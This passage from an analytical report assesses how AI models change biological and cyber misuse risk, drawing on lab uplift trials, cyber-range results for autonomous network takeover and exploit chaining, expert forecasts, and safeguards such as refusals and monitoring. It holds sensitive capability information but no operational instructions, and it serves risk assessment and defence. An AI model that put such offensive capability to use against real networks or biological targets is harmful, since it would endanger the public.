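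The models' age can't be the whole explanation, because o3 was already beating specialists on written questions when novices were using it in the laboratory. Test scores overstated how much the models of mid-2025 helped novices. We don't know whether test scores still overstate this help, and we can't find out from better scores alone.

The participants may also have used AI badly. They had four hours of training in it, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although photographs might have helped a model see what had gone wrong. METR points out that a trial like this measures the model's ability combined with the user's skill in using it. But people who used AI more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check. This is weak evidence that more practice wouldn't have helped, because people who were struggling may have asked more questions.

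METR doesn't know whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real-world uplift. A well-stocked laboratory and hourly pay make the work easier for both groups than it would be for someone in hiding. AI's help with later steps would matter less than the trial suggests if a real attacker would fail to get the materials, but more if the attacker would have years to learn to use AI well.

### Novices and trained users

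Trials with novices can test whether AI would let almost anyone carry out an attack. But the same help can make a much bigger difference to people with some training, because they are already closer to being able to complete all the steps.

Suppose a plan has six steps, and AI raises the chance of passing one of them from 10% to 50%. If a trained person has a 90% chance of passing each of the other five, their chance of completing the plan rises from about 6% to about 30%. If a novice has a 30% chance of passing each of those steps, their chance of completing the plan rises from about 0.02% to 0.12%. AI multiplies both people's chances by five, but the trained person's chance rises by about 240 times as many percentage points. Helping novices would therefore add more successful attacks than helping trained people only if more than about 240 novices tried for every trained person who did.

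That calculation assumes AI helps both people equally at the step. Trained people may gain less, because they already know much of what they could learn from a model. Several of the experts who tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic thought it was most helpful on subjects the user knew least about. One cautioned that this may be partly an illusion, since people have trouble recognising errors outside their own field.

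Trained people may also gain more, because they ask better questions and notice wrong answers. Anthropic found that people with more expertise got more scientific help from Mythos 5. It judged that a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 5, would give limited help to people who otherwise lacked the ability to develop such weapons, but was uncertain how much the model might speed up people who already had expertise.

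If the trials do study the wrong users, Anthropic's planning trials are the best available correction, since their participants had PhD-level training. Those participants produced no complete plan with any model up to Mythos Preview, so choosing novices can't be the only reason that uplift on the whole chain has looked small. But participants in these trials only wrote plans, the company that makes the models ran the trials, and Anterola and colleagues note that outsiders can't replicate them. None of the trials described here put trained people in a laboratory with AI, where the calculation above suggests a given amount of help would matter most.

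METR wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, but expects them to be considerably harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit than undergraduates, and success is harder to define when the work is new than when there is a known procedure. A trial that measured how far AI can help skilled people get in dangerous work would also need careful oversight, because participants might become more capable by taking part.

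## Tests of AI on whole cyberattacks

Researchers can test an AI model on a whole cyberattack by building a cyber range, a copy of a company's network with nothing valuable on it. They let the model attack it from the first step to the last and count how often it finishes. This directly measures how often whole attacks succeed, so nobody has to multiply estimates for separate steps. No biology trial has followed people through a whole chain of steps, and nobody could responsibly run one.

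### Looking for the expensive stages

Most early tests of AI hacking gave models separate puzzles, and defenders couldn't tell from a high score what to do about it. Google DeepMind tried to connect such tests to real attacks in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025). The researchers started from more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's threat intelligence group. They chose seven common types of attack and divided them into the same phases as Hutchins and colleagues. They then looked for bottlenecks by studying timelines of past break-ins and asking experts how many resources attackers had spent on each phase. The 12,000 records show what attackers tried to do with AI, but not how much it helped them.

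Rodriguez and colleagues judge a bottleneck by how much time, effort and knowledge it takes to get through, rather than by how many attempts fail there. Finding a flaw that nobody else knows about, for instance, can take an expert months. A well-funded group may get through such a demanding stage nearly every time, while the difficulty keeps everyone else from trying. The researchers think the main danger of advanced AI in this field is that it could make these stages quick and easy.

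How much AI lowers the cost of an attack depends heavily on which stage it makes cheaper. Suppose one stage accounts for 80% of the cost, and AI makes it ten times cheaper. The whole attack then costs 28% as much as before, so the same budget pays for about 3.6 times as many attempts. If AI does the same for a stage that accounts for 5% of the cost, the budget pays for only about 5% more attempts. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore want to track the cost of a "basket" of typical attacks, much as statisticians track the price of groceries to measure inflation.

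In a trial of the method, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 unpublished challenges aimed at the bottlenecks, including one of the 12 hardest. It often made small errors in its commands or kept trying slight variations of an approach that had failed. These problems hurt its performance most on tasks with many steps. The result is now out of date, but the method is still useful for deciding which stages to watch. It can't show whether a model that does well at each stage could complete them all in one attempt.

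The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety policy, which Anterola and colleagues reproduce, also uses the idea of a bottleneck. A model has "High" cyber capability if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets or by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. A model can therefore reach the threshold without finishing a chain. That is a sensible precaution, though removing one bottleneck may leave another. If 5% of attackers can pass the hardest step and 10% can pass the next hardest, making the hardest step easier may do no more than double the success rate.

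OpenAI put its model GPT-5.5 in this category in April 2026. The other companies' policies were hard to compare with OpenAI's. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much harm a model would add. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, but the company still restricted access to Mythos Preview.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built the best-known range, "The Last Ones" (Folkerts et al., 2026). The range simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first exploring it to taking it over completely. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, a person would need about 20 hours to finish.

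| Model | Date of result | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |

Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports the first score for GPT-5.5, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the May scores. Anterola and colleagues give the six completions alongside Mythos Preview's release in April, but AISI got that score from a newer version of the model. The newer version was also the first to finish AISI's second range, which simulates industrial equipment, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The April version had got stuck in the part with ordinary office computers. AISI points out that a model's abilities can change noticeably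 without a new release.

A model with a 20% chance of finishing each attempt would still fail all ten about one time in nine, so Opus 4.6 may not have been much worse than GPT-5.5. But the difference between finishing none and finishing six is too large to be due to chance.

Anterola and colleagues propose that companies should strengthen their safeguards as soon as a model's completion rate on this range is distinguishable from zero. To keep the decision from depending on one lucky attempt, they require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, but a single success is enough to put it there. A model that finishes 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, and a 92% chance in fifty. Running more attempts would reduce the role of luck more than the confidence interval does.

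A model can do well on separate tasks and still usually fail to finish the whole chain. In April, Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level puzzles, each of which tests a particular skill, but finished 30% of its attempts at the range. Completion can then rise so fast because small gains on each step compound over many steps. A model that passes each of 32 steps 95% of the time will finish 19% of its attempts, and one that passes each step 98% of the time will finish 52%.

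The steps are probably not equally hard, however. If they were, a model that completed 16 of the 32 steps on average, as Opus 4.6 did, would complete all 32 in about one attempt in five. Opus 4.6 never did. That could be bad luck, but Folkerts and colleagues also found that the bottlenecks were in later stages.

Some of the improvement may have come from one hard skill, which is working out how to use a weakness once an attacker has found it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, judged Mythos Preview a major advance at this. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to turn known flaws in a web browser into working attacks, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when the company repeated the exercise, though the test left out the browser's outer defences. Anthropic's researchers write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas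 and colleagues, 2026) that they were most worried by the model's ability to combine such pieces into complete attack chains.

### What the range leaves out

The Last Ones is a small network that nobody is defending, and it lacks many of the defensive tools that companies use. The test starts with the attacker already inside, and a model is not penalised for setting off alarms. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which introduces a rival set of tests, says that existing tests of this kind tend to use small networks with fixed attack paths.

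The range therefore measures barriers much better than safeguards, because it removes nearly all the risk of getting caught. Suppose each of the 32 steps had a 5% chance of alerting someone who could stop the attack. An attacker would get through all of them unnoticed only 19% of the time, which would reduce a 60% completion rate to about 12%. With a 1% chance at each step, the rate would be about 43%. A model might also attack more quietly if it had a reason to, but the range does not test this.

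AISI has since built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, gives the results from the hardest, Zero Energy. This range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers planted no route through it, so a model has to find one that nobody intended. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra solved it 11 times before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

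This answers the complaint that models only succeed on weak networks with a path laid out for them, but not the one about defenders. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Twelve successes in twelve attempts suggest a true success rate of at least about 74%, but only on this network. Like the worm that repeats one trick, a model may always succeed against one target and always fail against another.

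A model's speed and cost may matter as much as its score. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. If a company's defenders took 24 hours on average to notice an intruder, an attacker who needed 20 hours would have a 43% chance of finishing unnoticed, while a model that needed five hours would have an 81% chance. If most runs cost close to $50, money will hardly limit the number of attempts.

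### Two estimates of the same chance

Anterola and colleagues modelled AI-assisted attacks by organised criminals and estimated the chance of success in two ways. They got about 8.4% by multiplying estimates for the separate stages, and 60%, about seven times as much, from the newer Mythos Preview's six completions in ten attempts.

Luck can't explain the difference, because an attacker with an 8.4% chance of finishing each attempt would finish six or more out of ten only about once in 18,000 sets. The choice of model explains some of it. GPT-5.5 finished two of its ten attempts in April, and an attacker with an 8.4% chance would do at least that well about one time in five.

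The two figures also describe different attacks. Anterola and colleagues took their stage estimates from Barrett and colleagues' 2025 study of ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment, whereas the range simulates the takeover of a network. Barrett and colleagues found that AI would help most in two of the earlier stages, but the range's bottlenecks come later. When Anterola and colleagues varied their estimates for the two bottleneck stages to check how much this mattered, the product moved only between about 5% and 12%. Their figures imply that even certain success at both stages would raise it to no more than about 15%, so most of the gap must have another cause.

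The two figures may differ because they have different starting points. The stage estimates include getting into the network, whereas attacks on the range start inside it. If attackers got in 14% of the time and then completed 60% of their attacks, their overall chance would be 8.4%, and the two figures would agree exactly. Nobody has shown that 14% is right, but it isn't absurd. The borrowed estimates also predate Mythos Preview and concern companies that presumably had at least some defences.

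The multiplication also doesn't account for the possibility that attackers who pass one stage are more likely to pass the others. Suppose there are six stages, each with a pass probability of about 66%. If the stages were independent, the chance of passing all six would be about 8.4%. If the same attackers always passed all six, it would be 66%, which is close to the result on the range. Links between stages could therefore account for most of the gap by themselves, although the evidence doesn't show how strong they are.

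The product formula still holds if its pass probabilities are conditional and all refer to the same target, but errors in those probabilities compound quickly. An attacker with a 66% chance of passing each of six stages has about an 8% chance of passing them all, while a 92% chance at each stage gives about 60%. An analyst who moderately underestimated the attacker at every stage could therefore underestimate the overall chance of success by a factor of about seven.

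Anterola and colleagues treat the 8.4% as a placeholder and use the range's 60% in their main calculation. The range tests the whole attack, so its result is a reasonable measure of what a model can do. It is a less reasonable estimate of the success rate against real companies, because nobody was defending the range's network. The success rate also depends on how much an attacker spends. When AISI raised the limit on the text a model could process from 10 million to 100 million tokens (fragments of words), performance improved by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

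### Safeguards that only make attacks tedious

Some safeguards stop an attacker outright, while others make the work so slow and dull that most people give up. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, argue that AI may considerably weaken the second kind. Models running in large numbers get through tedious work quickly, so they think defenders should reconsider layers that make an attack "tedious, rather than impossible". They expect what they call "hard barriers" to remain important. (These are safeguards, not barriers in the sense used so far.)

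Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) turns this into advice for companies. It counts text-message login codes among the tedious safeguards and prefers physical security keys. For a company's internal network, it recommends "network paths that do not exist rather than paths that are merely inconvenient".

Tedious safeguards had relied on attackers' limited patience. The attacker in Lohn's learning model who fails 285 times before breaking fifteen layers would need about 50 hours at ten minutes a try. A hundred copies of an AI model, all trying the same layer at once, would usually need only about two and a half hours to break all fifteen.

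But the copies would also fail far more often, and every failed try is a chance for someone to notice. A tedious safeguard can therefore still be useful if failed tries set off an alarm and defenders respond within minutes or hours. Without an alarm, it may offer very little. Anthropic rather neglects this difference in its advice when it groups limits on how fast someone can try with the other tedious measures, since such limits also give defenders time to respond.

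Some evidence suggests that good layers of defence can stop an AI's attack. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview search the core of the Linux operating system for flaws. It found many, including several that an attacker could trigger from another computer. But after several thousand scans, it hadn't turned any of these into a successful attack from outside, which Carlini and colleagues attribute to Linux's defence in depth. The model did much better when it started with an ordinary user's access to the machine, combining two or more flaws to gain complete control in nearly a dozen cases.

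The layers worked against an outsider but not against someone who had already completed the first steps. In a separate test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the model found no new way out of an isolated computing environment that was up to date and properly set up. Both results show that strong layers could stop a very capable model, but they date from April 2026, before the models that solved Zero Energy, and the same layers may not stop those newer models.

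### Defenders have the same models

A model that can find software flaws for attackers can also find them for the software's maintainers, and it may be able to repair them too. Carlini and colleagues write that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws within weeks. Professional reviewers checked 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. A thousand runs on one operating system cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

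Defenders also have to complete a chain of steps. After they find a flaw, someone has to confirm it, write a repair, test the repair and install it on every affected computer. By the time Carlini and colleagues published their results, the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to fixing them, and developers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the potential flaws that the model had found.

Attackers gain from any delay by defenders. In Lohn's model, where an attacker breaks layers while defenders repair them, three layers were enough against one attacker. If AI cuts the breaking time from five days to half a day and repairs still take ten days, the defenders need 21 layers. If repairs also become ten times faster, three are enough again. Anthropic therefore advises companies to repair internet-facing systems within 24 hours of a working attack becoming available. It also suggests having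 an AI model investigate every alarm first, while people still make decisions such as when to shut a system down.

Repairs can also stop many attackers at once if their models tend to exploit the same flaws. In Anthropic's browser test, almost every successful run of Mythos Preview relied on the same two flaws, even from different starting points. Fixing both would have blocked nearly all of those attacks, but it wouldn't have ended the problem, because the model still did better than its predecessors when Anthropic removed both flaws from the test.

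Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run, after a difficult transition. They point out that people also worried that earlier tools that search automatically for flaws would help attackers, and that these tools now mostly help defenders. The precedent is encouraging, but the earlier tools didn't carry out the rest of the attack. The prediction also comes from a company that sells the models.

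Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in harm if defenders got no help from AI. About 73% of this comes from common crimes such as email fraud, which need few steps and little skill. If defensive AI prevented three-quarters of the harm from these crimes, the total would fall to about $31 billion. Preventing all of it would still leave about $18 billion. These figures depend on the modellers' own assumptions, so the proportions are more informative than the amounts.

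Defenders may not have long to prepare. GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview's first score on The Last Ones within weeks. In AISI's cyber tests in 2025, models that anyone can download trailed the best models by six to ten months. AISI's later tests found a smaller gap, but AISI warns that this doesn't predict how soon downloadable models will match the most recent jumps in capability.

Extra time wouldn't help with some equipment, because nobody can patch it. Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) says that devices such as fridges, thermostats and industrial control systems shouldn't connect freely to the internet. It recommends putting unpatchable systems behind more restrictive layers, including a firewall that is kept up to date.

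## Expert forecasts and risk models for biological misuse

Biological attacks have no equivalent of a cyber range, and there are almost no past cases to count, so estimates of the risk rest on judgement. Some researchers ask experts for the overall probability of a disaster, while others split the disaster into parts, estimate the probability of each and multiply them.

### What the experts expect

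In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% at the lower rate and 14% at the higher one.

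The generalist forecasters gave similar answers, according to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its own study. Most participants thought no model would match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

Taken literally, the experts' answers imply a risk of 1.5% from then on, but few people seem to have drawn that conclusion. When Parry and colleagues later surveyed 77 forecasters and experts about the trial of novices in a laboratory, the median estimate of outbreak risk was again 0.3%, even though their question used a wider definition that included outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. The two surveys had different samples, so their results are only roughly comparable.

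o3 passed the test without being years ahead of schedule at everything, but the original question probably led people to imagine an AI that was. Someone who expects a milestone after 2030, and has to suppose that it arrives by early 2026, will probably picture AI that is also years early at other tasks, including practical help in a laboratory.

The experts also considered safeguards at two points in the chain, knowledge and materials. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that their median estimate of the risk was 1.25% if AI had enabled half of all non-experts to do the practical work of making a virus. The median fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required suppliers of genetic material to check customers and orders.

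On these figures, the two safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. But checks on orders would also hinder attackers who never used AI, so part of the reduction may be in the baseline risk. The experts were also judging the safeguards in a hypothetical scenario, where it is easy to assume that safeguards work.

### A two-hundredfold disagreement

Answers varied widely around these medians. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of respondents put the yearly risk at 0.005% (one outbreak in 20,000 years) or less, and another quarter put it at 1% (one in a century) or more. If every answer had equal weight, the highest quarter alone would bring the average to at least 0.25%. The average therefore depends mostly on how much weight the most worried respondents are given.

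Even ten years without such an outbreak would be only weak evidence that the yearly risk is 0.3% rather than 1.5%. The chance of getting through ten years without one is 97% at the lower risk and still 86% at the higher.

We can at least check the same people's accuracy on questions that have answers. Parry and colleagues had asked them to predict the results of the laboratory trial, in which 6.6% of novices with only the internet and 5.2% of those with AI completed the core tasks. The median superforecaster (someone with a record of accurate predictions) expected 8% without AI and 16% with it, while the median virologist expected 30% and 40%. The virologists may have been so used to the work that they forgot how hard it is, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's weapons veterans did.

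However, there were only 17 virologists, and other evidence doesn't favour forecasters over experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked predictions 169 people made in 2022 on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall. Also, the 15 people who had predicted the trial best did not have a very different view of the danger; their median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.18%.

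In the surveys, experts expected AI to match virologists on a written test much later than it did, and they expected it to help novices in the laboratory much more than it did. Because these errors are in opposite directions, it is hard to say whether they raise or lower the experts' estimates of the overall risk.

### From a gain in the laboratory to a rise in risk

Three months after the first survey, Parry and colleagues told respondents the trial's results and asked again. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The estimates also moved closer together, but respondents had seen one another's forecasts, so some may simply have adjusted theirs to match.

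Parry and colleagues then asked people how they would estimate the risk of an outbreak if a repeat of the trial with newer models had different results. A fivefold gain, with 25% of the AI group completing the core tasks compared with 5% of the others, raised the median estimate from 0.3% to 0.7%, which they describe as a twofold rise. If half of the participants succeeded, the median was 1.3%.

If every attacker becomes five times as likely to pass one stage, and nothing else changes, every attacker becomes five times as likely to complete the chain, however hard the other stages are. The product formula therefore doesn't explain why the risk rose less than the success rate. The risk rises less when the improvement affects only part of the risk, or when the people it helps do worse at the other stages.

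Parry and colleagues counted accidental leaks as human-caused, but better instructions for novices would probably do little to cause leaks from professional laboratories. Suppose accidents made up 0.2 of the original 0.3 percentage points and that this part stayed the same. A rise to 0.7% would then mean that the risk from deliberate attacks had gone from 0.1% to 0.5%, a fivefold increase. The respondents' answers are therefore compatible with a gain that carries over in full to deliberate attacks. This split is hypothetical, but a large share for accidents is plausible. The panel in *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology* tended to be most concerned about naturally occurring pathogens, then about accidental releases of them, and then about deliberate releases.

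People who can already do the practical work gain little from an AI model that teaches it to novices, so whatever risk they pose stays about the same.

Success at one stage may also be linked to success at the others. Someone who gets through the practical work only because of AI may be less patient or less organised than people who manage without it, and so more likely to fail at obtaining materials or at release. Respondents thought the trial's tasks were a good guide to whether novices could complete longer laboratory work. They saw a weaker connection with outbreaks, which also require the other stages and someone who wants to cause one.

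The forecasters didn't expect a fivefold gain soon. Their median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Interpolating between their own figures gives an outbreak risk of only about 0.4% at an 11% success rate. But experts had been off by at least five years on the virology test, so there is some reason to doubt their timing here.

### Barriers that fall together

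Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, built the risk up from its parts. The report considers only attackers who work alone or in groups of up to five, and only epidemics with more than 10,000 deaths. Its model multiplies six quantities:

- the number of people with enough education and money
- the share of them who could do the practical work
- the share who could also overcome obstacles outside the laboratory, such as detection
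- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack starts an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people could already carry out the necessary work. Very few of them would want to, so the estimated yearly chance of an epidemic is about 0.15%, with a plausible range from 0.02% to 1.4%. Righetti then supposes that AI raises the share of science graduates who can do the practical work by ten percentage points and helps people plan. The number of capable people would then rise to 981,000, and the yearly chance of an epidemic to about 1%, before any new safeguards.

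The number of capable people therefore rises about tenfold, but the risk rises only sevenfold, because the newly capable people are less inclined to attack. Righetti assumes that a trained biologist who could carry out an attack is ten times as likely to try as a science graduate who could. Righetti also assumes that AI makes the graduates twice as likely to try, since people are more willing to attempt something they expect to work. This doubling is a guess about the psychology of people who have never attacked anyone, and without it the report's central estimates imply that the risk would rise only four- or fivefold.

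Many of the experts Righetti interviewed compared the barriers to biological misuse to Swiss cheese. They knew of no single hard step that stops every attempt, or whose removal would make every attempt succeed. Removing one barrier does less harm if the others are strong, and the effects of removing several multiply.

In the model, expected deaths start at 2,000 a year. They stay below 10,000 if the only change is that 10% of science graduates can do the practical work, and below 33,000 if the only change is that one capable graduate in a million tries each year. With both changes, they exceed 100,000. An official who tested each change separately and added up the results would miss more than half of the expected deaths.

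Impatience is also a barrier. Righetti estimates that, of the people willing to spend a month on such a plan, about a third would persist for three months and 8% for a year. The evidence comes mostly from bomb plots and surveys, roughly checked against how long people stick to diets and gym memberships. If these figures are right, about four times as many people would persist to the end of a three-month plan as a year-long one. But AI would make much difference only if it helped the people who give up early, because they are the majority.

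| | What counts | Yearly risk at the start | With the assumed gain from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, experts | Human-caused epidemic, over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Parry and colleagues, all respondents | Human-caused outbreak, at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Righetti | Epidemic from an attack by one to five people, over 10,000 deaths | 0.15% | 1% |
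| Righetti's reviewers | The same | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The estimates in the table look close, but they are not independent. Righetti's reviewers, six experts and five superforecasters, had read a draft with the author's numbers before giving their own. Righetti also helped run the survey by Williams and colleagues, and used its answers in the model. Even so, some reviewers gave ranges for the same quantity that didn't overlap. The uncertainty also grew as the reviewers multiplied their estimates together. Their typical range spanned a factor of about ten for the number of people, a hundred for the chance of an epidemic and a thousand for the deaths.

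### Why one paper gives no number

Anterola and colleagues apply the product formula to biology as well as to cybercrime. They think AI has helped most with knowledge, and that barriers to materials, practical work and release still limit the attack as a whole. Even a very large gain in knowledge may therefore leave an attacker's chance of success low.

However, a risk that remains low may still have increased. Suppose attackers have a 20% chance of getting past the knowledge stage and a 1% chance of getting through everything after it. They succeed once in 500 attempts. If AI gives them all the knowledge they need, they succeed once in 100, which is still rare. Now suppose automation raises the 1% to 10%. They succeed once in 10 attempts, compared with once in 50 without the earlier gain in knowledge. That gain can look harmless for years, yet make attacks five times as likely to succeed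 once the later stages become easier.

Anterola and colleagues have this kind of combination in mind when they draw on Righetti. If automated laboratories and design tools turn physical difficulties into problems of information, AI will lower several barriers at once. They cite research on such tools as a sign that the physical barriers are already eroding, though they concede that none of it demonstrates a complete attack. The comfort people take from those barriers is therefore "a monitored, time-limited assumption rather than a standing fact". Monitoring may be hard to arrange, because none of the tests they list measures the release stage. Even now, the barriers may protect people less than they appear to, because some stages can be completed in more than one way.

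Anterola and colleagues calculated the expected harm from cybercrime in dollars, but declined to do the same for biology because they couldn't observe any of the three quantities they would have to multiply. Sophisticated attempts are almost unknown, nobody has measured how often an attempt succeeds at every step, and the number of deaths is hypothetical. There may therefore never be evidence to contradict a bad estimate for biological attacks, whereas breach reports or cyber range results will sooner or later contradict a bad estimate for cyberattacks.

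Experts could still supply the numbers, as they did for Righetti. But Anterola and colleagues want estimates for every stage, measured against an explicit starting point and accepted across companies, and nobody has published such estimates. They therefore describe only the threshold they would set if they had them. It would be crossed if simulations gave at least a 10% chance that AI had multiplied attackers' success by more than an agreed factor, such as two, and if the gain came mainly from the stages after the knowledge stage.

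The two papers disagree less than it seems, because they consider different uses for numerical estimates. Righetti's range for the scenario with AI runs from 0.15% to about 13% a year. That may be precise enough to decide whether the problem deserves money and attention. It is much too wide for a rule about when a company must hold back a model, since the company and its auditor could each choose a defensible figure and reach opposite conclusions.

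### Agents that operate specialist tools

*Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, explains that researchers used to divide the biological risks of AI into two kinds. Chatbots might give novices knowledge that experts already had. Specialist models trained on biological data might help experts design something more dangerous, but novices lacked the expertise to operate them, which kept the two risks separate.

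AI agents, which can write code and carry out long tasks, are now blurring this division because some can operate specialist tools themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, explains in its brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that users of such tools have had to know which tool suits the task, how to prepare the data and how to interpret the results. An agent can weaken this barrier without advancing biology, by doing work that the user would otherwise need training to do.

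The Frontier Model Forum wants developers to test agents and tools in combination, because separate tests could miss abilities that appear only when the two work together. Analysts who use the product formula have a similar problem if they change one pass probability at a time, because a single agent may raise several at once. An agent may also replace a skilled colleague who might have refused to help or told someone.

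So far, the risk from coding agents is mostly hypothetical. The firmest evidence in the brief is that agents can manage some initial tasks in choosing and operating tools, which is far from completing the whole chain of steps. A design on a computer must still be physically made, and Righetti and colleagues expect checks at that point to hold up better against coding agents than software-only safeguards.

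They also think that a lack of data may remain a strong barrier, though they are unsure. AlphaFold 2, an AI model that predicts protein shapes, probably cost about $1 million to train. Its training data cost about $12 billion and took scientists decades to gather. If other biological models depend on data to the same extent, an agent that makes programming almost free would remove only a tiny part of the cost. Some problems may need much less data, but nobody can say in advance which ones.

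### The sceptics' case

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) argue that concern about AI and biological risk goes further than the evidence supports. They reviewed research on chatbots as sources of information and on specialist tools as design aids, and found much of it speculative or thin. One early study warned that chatbots would spread dangerous abilities widely, but it didn't compare them with an ordinary internet search. Studies that made that comparison, including one by OpenAI with 100 participants, found no statistically significant gain from using chatbots.

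Peppin and colleagues also knew of no study that connected better access to information with success at the later stages. They concluded that the AI of the time posed no immediate risk, and asked researchers to analyse the whole chain, including materials and practical skill, instead of testing only what information a model can provide. *Virologist Opinions* similarly argues that judging AI only by its theoretical potential for misuse may overestimate the risk. Rules based on that potential could hold back useful research without making anyone much safer.

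Much of this criticism was fair, but its conclusion about risk is weak because the studies were small and used models from 2023 and 2024. Two trials published in February 2026, including the laboratory trial with novices, have since begun to move the subject "from the theoretical to the empirical", in the words of *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026). The laboratory trial's main result gave the sceptics some support.

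Righetti's model looks much like the whole-chain analysis that Peppin and colleagues asked for, but they could reasonably call it speculative too. Its result is no better founded than the six estimates it multiplies, and Righetti rates the available evidence as low for three of them: how many people could do the practical work, how many would try, and how likely an attack is to start an epidemic.

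The sceptics also rely on judgement. They describe the later stages as formidable, but the historical record behind that view predates any help from AI. Peppin and colleagues want policymakers to concentrate on more precise threat models and better experiments. Righetti doubts that research will remove the uncertainty before governments and companies have to decide, and argues for targeted safeguards that preserve most of AI's benefits to science and medicine.

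## What is known about the safeguards along the chain

Some of the targeted safeguards that Righetti favours already exist. AI companies restrict what their models will help with, suppliers of synthetic DNA check orders, and health agencies watch for outbreaks. These layers act on different parts of Anterola and colleagues' equation for expected harm. Safeguards on AI models and materials lower an attacker's chance of success, outbreak detection and vaccines lower the harm from each success, and discouraging would-be attackers lowers the number of attempts.

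The equation multiplies these three numbers, so a tenfold cut in any of them reduces expected harm tenfold. The choice between layers therefore depends on how large a cut each can achieve and whether that cut would last after technology changes the steps.

| Safeguard | What it is tied to | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Model refusals | Use of that model, at any step | The model recognising a harmful request |
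| Monitoring of AI use | Use of that model, at any step | Someone following up the warnings |
| Limits on access to a model | Use of that model, at any step | Good judgement about who should have it |
| DNA synthesis screening | Obtaining genetic material | Suppliers checking orders and customers |
| Outbreak detection | No step | A fast response |
| Protection of the public | No step | Preparation long before an attack |

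### Safeguards on the model

If AI would remove a step from a chain by doing the work, a model that refuses leaves the step in place, along with its barrier and any safeguard tied to it. Persuading the bank to keep the PIN would protect its customers in the same way. No other layer can preserve a step like this, because the others all act on whatever steps remain.

Refusals work at once, without anyone having to step in, but the model has to base them on the information in a conversation. Monitoring can cover a person's behaviour over weeks, but it is difficult because attackers are so rare. If one person among a million users is planning an attack, a monitoring program that flags every attacker and 1% of everyone else would flag about 10,000 innocent people along with the attacker. A company can refuse a request from each of them without doing much harm, but it can't ask the police to investigate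 them all.

Limits on access make the decision depend on who is asking rather than on the request. This helps because a vaccine laboratory and someone with worse intentions may ask the same question about a virus. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that attach to 14 chosen targets, an important step in developing drugs. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, the company acknowledged that such abilities could also help people develop weapons, and it did not make them generally available in its most capable model.

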